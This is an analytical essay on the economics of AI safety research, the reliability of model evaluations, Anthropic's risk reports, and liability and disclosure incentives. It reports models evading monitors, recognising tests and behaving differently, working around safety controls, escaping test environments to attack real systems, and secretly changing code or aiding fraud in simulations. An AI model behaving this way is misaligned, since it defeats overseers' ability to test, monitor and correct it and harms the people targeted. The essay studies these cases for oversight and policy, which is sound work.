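A government that pays for safety research may also want to know how much each month of the research reduces the danger. Two papers by the economist Li Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), use the same model of an AI company but reach nearly opposite conclusions about the value of knowing this.

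The company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. The monthly hazard, the rate at which humans permanently lose control of AI, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is how capable the best model is, h is the danger of running a model of that capability, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Gan calls S knowledge, but in the model it works purely as a direct effect. It lowers the hazard whether or not the regulator learns anything about the risk. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, meaning how fast S grows for a given share of computing power.

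Gan takes the main numbers from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that full-speed development would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way would be 75%, or around 40% if the government capped each company's risk. AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

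Gan converts these judgments into an estimate of safety research productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the fall from 75% to 40%, with the company still giving 5% of its computing power to safety. This implies that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the real figure, so the results depend on the example being right.

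In *Risk Ceilings*, the regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month, about a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It has to keep both promises at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, and productivity were at the fitted value, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. If productivity could be less than 57% of the fitted value, the task could take more than 30 months even with all the computing power, so no plan can guarantee both promises.

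Gan then constructs a plan that works at 69% or more of the fitted value. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of that power for development, instead of half, and uses the rest for safety. Customers get nothing until development ends, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had.

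If the regulator has evidence that the productivity of safety research is no lower than the fitted value, it can choose a plan under which customers lose less. The company works only on safety for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers lose 4.1% over the five years, almost nine percentage points less than they would without that evidence.

Some of that saving comes from accepting more risk. The expensive plan is designed for weak research, so if productivity equals the fitted value, it leaves only a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 8% under the cheap plan. A regulator that cared only about keeping its promises would count switching to the cheap plan as a pure gain, but one that also cared about risk below the ceiling might prefer to keep the expensive plan.

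The fall from 13% to 4.1% is also the benefit of a favourable result, not the expected benefit of doing a study. If a study had an even chance of ruling out the lower productivities, and the regulator would otherwise keep the expensive plan, the expected saving would be about 4.5 points. Gan gives no probabilities for the different productivities, so the expected saving can't be calculated from the model alone.

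In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the regulator tries to minimize risk while holding customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development, or about two months' worth. It must set the shares of computing power before it knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In one, research has only a quarter of its fitted productivity. In others, knowledge gained on weak models gives less protection against strong ones, or the danger continues after development ends. In three, safety work also makes models more capable, which Gan calls spillover.

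Gan picks the shares that come closest, in the worst case, to what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. In the ten cases without spillover, committing to these shares in advance raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the informed choice, even with much larger budgets.

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If freed computing power can go to customers as soon as development ends, the chosen rule gives 14.5% of computing power to safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 97% if research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, 58% at the fitted value and 31% if research is 1.5 times as productive. News about productivity would therefore be alarming or reassuring, but the regulator already spends its whole budget on safety and would not act on the news, so the value of that information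 is by definition zero.

Spillover is different because a regulator that knew about it could get more safety within the same budget. If safety work also speeds up development, customers get better models sooner, so they lose less from a given amount of safety research. In Gan's example, not knowing whether there is spillover raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Finding out would eliminate that increase, but finding out whether productivity is weak would not reduce it.

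The two papers disagree about the value of measuring productivity because their regulators have different decisions left to make. A regulator that has promised a level of safety must still work out how much to spend, which depends on productivity, while one that has promised to spend a certain amount has already settled this.

But productivity matters a great deal to whoever sets the budget. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the chosen rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. At the fitted value, the rule reduces it from 75% to 58%. A legislature might ask customers to give up two months of services for a 17-point reduction but not for a one-point reduction. Gan says that the exercise does not estimate the value of measuring productivity in general, and the choice of budget is one of the things it leaves out.

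Neither paper models a regulator that learns from the safety research it orders. In reality, a company that had spent three months on this research would have some evidence of how much it had achieved, and the regulator could use that evidence to tighten or relax the plan. This is another reason to do some safety research early. Someone would have to measure how much the research had reduced the hazard, because the number of papers or corrected faults could rise while the hazard stayed the same. They would also have to check whether the protection lasts. In *Risk Ceilings*, if half of the early knowledge becomes useless as models get stronger, a plan that puts safety research first needs a productivity above the fitted value.

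### When safety work removes the warning signs

Some people in AI safety argue that when research reduces a risk, it can also reduce the information available to everyone else. Governments and companies put more effort into safety when they see failures and worry about them. As failures become rarer, the worry fades and the effort falls again. Effort therefore stays at whatever level seems adequate for the failures people have noticed, which may be much less than the real danger requires.

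If this is right, a charity that funds work to make today's models misbehave less may achieve little, because the misbehaviour would have led somebody else to do that work. The charity could even do harm. Once models are capable enough, the first serious failure might be irreversible, so the failures of weaker models could be the only warnings people get. A project that prevents those failures might also prevent the law or treaty they would have led to.

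Companies sometimes react this way. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

The release example gives an idea of how much value is lost when a warning disappears. Suppose today's model sometimes misbehaves for the same reason that would make the next model dangerous. The misbehaviour is then a test of the next model that takes no extra work. If it is as accurate as the developer's test, it is also worth 4.1 at a 10% chance of danger and 2.22 at a 2% chance. A patch that stops the misbehaviour but leaves its cause in place destroys this value. The patch may still be worth making if it prevents more harm today than the warning would have prevented later.

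Work that removes dangers can make the remaining ones harder to find. The project at the start of this section halved the danger and left the test's catch rate at 80%. But engineers usually fix the faults they can see. Out of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test catches 8. If the engineers fix 5 of those 8, the test catches only 3 of the 5 dangerous models that remain, and its catch rate falls to 60%. The whole project is then worth 4.55 instead of 6.55.

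A developer that didn't notice the change would also be too confident. It would think a model that passed had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure was 2.3%. This is the mistake in Pettigrew's handkerchief example, where someone accepts true evidence without understanding how it was produced. So it matters whether a company has trained its models to appear safer than they are, and AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose this.

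The argument is weaker as a reason to leave faults unfixed. Governments may react late, or to the wrong thing, so a failure doesn't reliably lead to a good law. A small failure may also prompt just enough work to prevent the larger failure that would have convinced people. And real harm is a worse way to learn about a fault than laboratory research, which might have found it first.

More importantly, people can learn about a fault without it causing harm. If the developer in the example records the misbehaviour and its cause before applying the patch, it keeps the information worth 4.1 and prevents the harm. If it publishes the record, governments and other companies are warned too. The information is lost when a developer removes the symptom without recording it.

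A published finding may persuade fewer people than an actual attack. At a 2% chance of danger, if a report led people to stop a release half as often as a visible failure would, publication would keep half of the warning's value of 2.22. So publication answers the argument only to the extent that decision-makers take reports seriously. It still does better than a silent patch, which keeps none of the value.

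AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. The share might start at 5% and rise to 25% once the system was producing useful safety research without too much progress in capabilities. The rule is mainly meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because a company that did this would pay for the research and share the benefits with its competitors. But it would also make safety work less likely to conceal the problems it deals with.

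The group admits that too much openness could make the research less useful. A company that had to publish everything might keep its latest code and methods out of the experiments, and the results would reveal less about the models people actually use. The group therefore suggests some exceptions for code that would reveal trade secrets, and letting researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have access to the complete records.

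## How well do present tests reveal a model's risks?

In most of the examples so far, the developer knew how accurate its test was, but AI developers rarely know this. The test in the release example caught 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, so a pass lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%.

Suppose the catch rate is really 20%. Out of 100 models, the test clears 81 safe ones and 8 dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 9%, which is still above the break-even point of 4.8%. A developer that knew the true catch rate would hold the model back whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. A developer that still believed the rate was 80% would release on a pass, for an expected payoff of 0.81 × 10 − 0.08 × 200 = −7.9, which is worse than not testing.

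| True catch rate | Chance of danger after a pass | Value of the test if the developer knows the catch rate | Payoff if the developer believes it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 6.9% | 0 | −3.9 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 0 | −7.9 |

Misplaced trust in a weak test leads to a much smaller loss when the developer would have released the model anyway than when it releases the model because of the test. At a 2% chance of danger, a developer that treats the 20% test as the 80% test loses only 0.18 compared with not testing.

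If the developer thinks the test's catch rate is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, it should treat the rate as 50%. That is too low to justify a release at a 10% chance of danger, so the test has no value to the developer. Learning which rate is correct would be worth 2.05, half of 4.1, so research on the tests themselves also has informational value.

Researchers can estimate a catch rate by deliberately training models to misbehave and seeing how often the usual tests detect these planted dangers. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, included such trials in the evidence for its first risk report. A precise estimate requires many trials. If a test catches 8 of 10 planted dangers, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. That range includes rates below about 60%, at which the test is worthless to a developer facing a 10% chance of danger. Catching 24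 of 30 would narrow the range to between 61% and 92%. Even then, the estimate may be too high, because planted dangers may be easier to find than unintended ones.

### What each kind of test can show

In the table, a positive result is one that finds signs of danger.

| Kind of research | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model can do the task under test conditions | The testers could not get the model to do it |
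| Test of behaviour | The model sometimes misbehaves in situations like this | Misbehaviour is rare in situations like this, unless the model recognised the test |
| Examination of internals | The model may be computing something its answers don't reveal | Little, unless the method has reliably found similar things before |
| Study of people using the model | The model helps people like these with tasks like this | These people gained little in the time they had |

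A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Success is fairly strong evidence that it can, because a model is unlikely to complete a long, difficult task by luck. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that in 2025 models began completing cybersecurity tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. In 2023, they had completed only apprentice-level tasks.

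A model's success on a test is weaker evidence of risk if the scoring is poor. One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report released with its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September, warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not work biologically. The company plans to stop using the test.

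A model's failure on a test is usually weaker evidence than its success, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or tools, or it may have refused to help. Refusals lowered the scores in some of Anthropic's biology tests, so the company ran these on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused. In its 2025 report, Anthropic admitted that better prompting might noticeably improve its model's results on tests of sabotage.

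A capability test also stops being useful once every new model passes it. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology exam where experts average 0.221, it scored 0.58, and the two models before it scored 0.59 and 0.55. Anthropic was already treating such models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it already had safeguards, so another high score could hardly change what it did. Similarly, the company may skip its most laborious tests for models less capable than its best, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

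Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations and found cases where the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. One such case refutes the claim that a model never does this, but it doesn't show how often the model would do it in ordinary use, especially if the researchers searched for scenarios that brought it out.

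How much a clean test result can rule out depends on the number of trials. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model occasionally working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01%, 1,000 test scenarios would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. Monitoring found the behaviour only because it covered so much real use.

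Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For example, they can train a detector on the internal states from honest and dishonest answers, then run it on new answers. If the detector fires, researchers have a reason to investigate the model even if its answers look innocent. If it doesn't fire, the model may be honest, or its dishonesty may take a form missing from the training examples. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called its own work of this kind exploratory. At present, these methods are probably more useful for checking the other tests than for showing on their own that a model is safe.

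Studies of people come closest to measuring the harm a model could do. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model. They can't ask participants to release a pathogen, so they use safer tasks and have to guess how well the results apply to dangerous ones.

One exercise with Mythos 5.1 paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are some evidence that the model helps generalists catch up with specialists. But with only five teams, the graders could easily have missed a real difference. Every team also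 had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much the model added.

Anthropic also asked experts in biological and chemical weapons defence to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and the biologists' median score was 2. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot yet replace such specialists. The ratings are less informative about novices, who might get less out of the model than the experts did because it made errors that experienced users caught and others carried forward.

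### When a model recognises a test

Passing a test is evidence of how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves in roughly the same way when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

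Suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the catch rate in the release example falls from 80% to 40%. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%, the test becomes worthless once the model recognises about 26% of tests.

A safe model that recognises a test may behave just as it would have otherwise, but a dangerous model has a reason to behave differently, and the catch rate concerns only dangerous models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's argument that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. He argues that awareness undermines an assessment much more when the model is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer would reject, than when the model is typical. A study showing that awareness makes little difference to today's mostly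 well-behaved models would therefore not establish a high catch rate.

Awareness of being tested can also raise the false-alarm rate, because a model that takes a scenario for a game or an exercise may do things it would not do to real people.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to be deceiving the testers. During the sabotage tests, the testers monitored the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. To fool them, the model would have had to realise it was being tested and decide to hide its abilities without writing any of this down. It would also have had to show almost no sign of deception anywhere else Anthropic was watching.

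This argument depends on how reliable the written reasoning is. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. While outside reviewers were still reading the report, the company found what it called warning signs of evaluation awareness in two newer models that the report did not cover, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

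Developers need large safety margins as long as tests cannot rule out harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Singapore Consensus expresses the hope that better measurement will reduce the margins needed.

### Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose. Anthropic's reports are a useful case because they cover more than a year and outsiders have criticised them in detail.

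The 2025 pilot covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based its argument on three claims: that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company then examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data, and assessed how far each claim and Anthropic's monitoring made each route unlikely.

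Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Its staff could not agree on a more precise probability. The pilot was a rehearsal, because Opus 4 was less capable than the models for which the company expected to need such a report.

The February 2026 report covered all of Anthropic's models and four kinds of catastrophic risk, and it also assessed the company's safeguards. It again rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible, but the argument for that rating had changed. Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so the limits of its abilities were less reassuring than Opus 4's had been. Two of the four main claims now concerned whether the model had dangerous goals, and a third was that it could not undermine the tests for them. The rating therefore depended more on tests of behaviour, where a negative result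 is hard to interpret.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments that spring. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic had rated the risk that AI would speed up research enough to cause a catastrophe as very low, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the section did not adequately support this rating.

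In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of the work. METR was criticizing the argument for the "very low" rating, and the rating itself might still be correct. But a reader who took it at face value would have been like the developer who believed in an 80% catch rate without checking it.

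The rating for misalignment risk stayed at "very low" into the summer. The summary of a June system card described the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25. Seven weeks later, the August risk report raised the rating to "low".

The evidence that moved the rating came from tests of hacking ability. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Another organisation's misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned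 action against real people and organisations.

In both cases the testers had turned off safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the versions that the public can use. They show that a model that can hack may attack targets that nobody authorised. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered its three incidents only when it reviewed old tests after similar trouble at OpenAI, so they are also evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. Much of the case for a low rating is that the company would have noticed serious misbehaviour, but it had missed some until that review.

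Anthropic explained in its September system card that it raised the rating because it had become less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. This can be reasonable. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 0.1% if its arguments are sound and 5% if they are not, and gives a 10% chance that they are unsound. Its overall estimate is 0.59%. If an unexpected incident raises that 10% to 20%, the estimate rises to 1.08%, although the arguments are the same as before. (These figures are invented, because Anthropic's ratings are words.)

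Anthropic's August report downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against bioweapons misuse. No test of the model could have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company used its safeguards. The lapse also makes other undiscovered gaps more likely.

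### How much rests on judgment

In August, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment more formally. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

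Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true whatever the numbers are but does not help anyone find them. A company has to estimate most of the factors by judgment, and the errors multiply. If it put each of the three factors at a third of its true value, its estimate of the risk would be 27 times too low.

The evidence for different factors can also fail together. Anthropic's first claim in August was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight undetected. It acknowledged that if this were false, many of its other claims would fail too. A dozen reassuring results may be little more informative than one if they all depend on the model lacking such capabilities. In the release example, a model that passes two 80% tests has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous if the tests err independently, but the chance is still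 2.4% if both tests always give the same result.

Results in the September system card cast some doubt on this claim. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to outperform Mythos Preview, a model from April, in Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities. In one test, it completed a forbidden task undetected 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against the weaker monitoring system used at the time. Anthropic concluded that models had not become much better at evading its oversight and left the rating at "low". The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest deterioration in oversight.

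For automated research, Anthropic relies even more on judgment. It lowered its confidence in August, partly because it could no longer learn much from its most concrete tests. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, and the company didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. The most important evidence was the experience of its staff, who used the model every day and did not think it was close to replacing them.

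Staff experience comes from real work, which tests try to imitate, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. Such an error would exaggerate the danger, but it would still show that staff impressions can be inaccurate.

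Anthropic has built a replacement test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz gives a score of 62.8% for "Model 2", an internal model. Anthropic does not plan to release that model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). CoBench is harder to pass than the old tests and closer to the work in question, but the 85% threshold is Anthropic's judgment.

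A verbal rating is also hard to act on. A developer in the release example needs to know whether the chance of danger is above or below 4.8%, and "low" could mean either. Changes in the rating are more informative than its level, as long as the company uses the words consistently.

### What wider access would add

An outside evaluator that sees only a finished model can run only some of these tests. With a version that doesn't refuse requests, it can tell whether the model can't do a task or won't. With the model's written reasoning and internal states, it can look for signs that the model recognised the test. Records of real use would let it search for behaviour too rare to appear in a few thousand scenarios. It also needs the unpublished evidence to check Anthropic's argument, because the company removed many of its leading indicators of faster AI research from the public version of the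 August report.

METR's work shows how access affects testing. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR had ten business days to test the model and could see its written reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic held the same view, but the two conclusions are not independent because they rest largely on the same evidence.

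METR had seen more in an earlier pilot project, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' permission. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that its broad analysis and deep access had let it reach a conclusion about the limits of the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed. It also thought that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than assessing one model on its public release. A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it, as with Model 2.

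Access can also improve the company's own report. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot, it asked for more unpublished evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The August 2026 report received less of this scrutiny. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not.

Giving outsiders more access does not make a weak test strong, because a dangerous model that can recognise a test and hide can do so whoever runs it. But outsiders with enough access can estimate how often this happens. In the release example, trusting the 20% test led to an expected loss of 7.9, and knowing this rate would have shown that the test should be ignored.

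## Why would a company look for bad news about its own model, and publish it?

The company that builds a model can usually test it more thoroughly than anyone else, but it gets only part of the benefit of what it learns. If it finds a danger in time, the public avoids the harm, but the company may lose sales, pay a fine or have to withdraw the model.

Suppose the developer in the release example keeps the whole gain of 10 from a safe release but would bear only 20 of the 200 lost in a dangerous one, because the rest falls on people who could never make it compensate them. At a 10% chance of danger, releasing the model untested is worth 7 to the developer and −11 to society as a whole. With the test that catches 80% of dangerous models, the developer would hold back any model that failed, which would raise its own payoff to 7.7 and society's to 4.1. The test is therefore worth 0.7 to the developer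 and 15.1 to society, so the developer won't run it if it costs 1. If the developer would bear only 10 of the loss, even a free test would be worth nothing to it, because it would release the model even if the test flagged it.

### Liability and the duty to disclose

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. A developer that had to pay the full 200 would value the test at 4.1, as society would if it faced the same choice. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability gives firms a reason to investigate a danger when they can buy a conclusive answer at a fixed cost. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reports that later work found strict liability can fail to do this when the answer may be inconclusive. That exception may apply to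 AI developers, because tests of AI models are rarely conclusive.

Liability also deters less once the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer in the example owned only 20 and had no insurance, it would act as though the loss were 20, even if a court could order it to pay 200. In the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

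A government could instead make companies publish what they know about the risks of their products. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that mandatory disclosure is better for customers if companies know the same amount either way. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results.

Suppose the test is free, but a published flag costs the developer 10 in lost sales and legal trouble. If the developer may keep the result to itself, testing raises its payoff from 7 to 7.7, so it runs the test and holds back most of the dangerous models. If it must publish, testing lowers its payoff to 6, because the test flags 17% of models, so it releases the model untested. Society's payoff is then −11 instead of 4.1. In this example, the duty to disclose stops the developer from testing whenever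 a published flag would cost it more than about 4.

Polinsky and Shavell find that, for this reason, voluntary disclosure can be better for society both when firms are not liable and when they are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, voluntary and mandatory disclosure work equally well because customers expect compensation for any harm. Bad news therefore doesn't change what they will pay, and the firm has no reason to hide it.

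How much a company gains by keeping quiet depends on how customers interpret its silence. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied this in "Quality Testing and Disclosure" (1985). If customers know that a firm can test its product cheaply and may hide the result, they suspect the worst of a firm that publishes nothing, so the firm does better to test and publish. But if the law makes firms publish every result, customers can infer that a silent firm didn't test. They then treat its product as average, so a firm that fears a bad result can skip the test without arousing suspicion.

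Both papers identify the same flaw in requiring firms to disclose without requiring them to test. They differ on how much firms reveal voluntarily, which depends on whether customers can tell that a firm has tested. An AI company's customers know that it runs some tests, but they can't list all the tests it might have run, so their suspicion probably puts only weak pressure on it to publish.

### Innovating or investigating

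Testing also uses people and computing power that could have improved the product. Figueroa and colleagues build their model around this tradeoff. They mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks but never delivered them.

In the model, a firm puts a share p of its resources into investigating harm and the rest into developing its product. The investigation reveals the harm to everyone with probability p. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and charge a fine. If it doesn't know, it can investigate for itself or try to ban the product as a precaution, but it cannot impose a fine without proof. The firm chooses p to maximise

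chance of success × [p × profit if the harm is known + (1 − p) × profit if it is not]

The chance of success falls as p rises, so the firm investigates only if its profit is higher when people know the harm.

Suppose a successful product earns the firm 10 and gives consumers benefits of 10, but has a 15% chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm of 15 is less than the total benefit of 20, so society is better off allowing the product if nobody knows whether it is harmful. A regulator that counts only consumers would compare 15 with 10 and ban it. The law has to forbid bans without proof of harm to get the efficient decision.

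But a firm under this law does better if nobody learns the truth. Suppose that when the firm's own investigation reveals nothing, the regulator finds the answer half the time. The firm's expected profit is then 9.25, because the regulator bans the product only if it discovers the harm. If the firm's investigation reveals the truth, the expected profit is 8.5. Society would gain 6 from the firm's discovery, while the firm would lose 0.75, in addition to the resources the investigation took from development.

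At a 30% chance of harm, the expected harm is 30, and the efficient decision is to ban the product unless somebody shows it is safe. This would give the firm a strong reason to investigate if it could keep its profit from a product it proved safe. However, a regulator that ignores profits will also put too little effort into finding out which products are safe. To correct this, the law has to let the regulator charge the firm its whole profit of 10 for each product it allows. (Figueroa and colleagues note that the fine can also represent the price of a permit.) The firm then earns nothing whether or not it proves the product safe.

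The table gives the firm's expected profit in these two cases and under two less efficient rules, assuming that the regulator has a 50% chance of finding the answer itself and leaving out the cost of its investigation.

| Chance of harm | What the regulator does | Profit if the firm's investigation succeeds | Profit if it reveals nothing | Gain to society from its success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Allows unproven products (efficient) | 8.5 | 9.25 | 6 |
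| 15% | Bans unproven products | 8.5 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 30% | Bans unproven products, charges 10 for safe ones (efficient) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 30% | Bans unproven products, charges 4 for safe ones | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7 |

Under the two inefficient rules, the firm has a reason to investigate if moving the first 1% of its resources out of development lowers its chance of success by less than one percentage point. But the first rule bans products that would on average do more good than harm, and the second gives the regulator less reason to look for safe products itself.

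Figueroa and colleagues prove that whenever the rules lead the regulator to decide efficiently, the firm doesn't investigate. If the expected harm is smaller than consumers' benefit, no combination of fines, bans and budgets in the model can make the firm investigate, because the regulator will allow the product anyway.

They also calculate the best compromise for a product with a total benefit of 2, half of it for consumers. If the expected harm is 1.49, a planner who controlled everything would have the firm spend 40% of its resources on investigating. Under the best available rules, the firm spends nothing, because the loss from the regulator's worse decisions would exceed the gain from the firm's investigation. At an expected harm of 1.65, distorting the rules becomes worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%, compared with the planner's 43%.

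Competition lowers each firm's spending further. Suppose two firms compete for a market that only one can win, and an investigation by either reveals the harm for both. A firm that investigates pays the whole cost and falls behind in development, while its rival gets the same information. In a numerical example where a monopolist would spend 47.5% of its resources on investigating, each competitor spends nothing if the firm that invests more in development is almost sure to win. If luck matters more, each spends 18%, and there is a 33% chance that at least one of them discovers the harm. If luck matters even more, each spends 31% and the chance rises to 52%, which is higher than with a monopolist.

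Anthropic describes a market where a small lead matters. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. They also report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. These facts are consistent with the model, but nobody knows how much Anthropic would devote to safety work if it had no rivals.

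Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. One is that the firm can't modify its product after discovering the harm. An AI developer can often retrain a model, and it saves money by finding faults early. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that late discoveries could force the company to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". So a developer has good reason to look for faults that it can fix and that would otherwise come out later, but much less reason to look for a danger that it can't fix or that nobody would trace back to its model.

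The other assumption is that the investigation is public. If firms could hide what they found, Figueroa and colleagues expect that regulators would become more cautious, which might make firms investigate either more or less. The paper does not solve this case.

### Waiting for a rival's release

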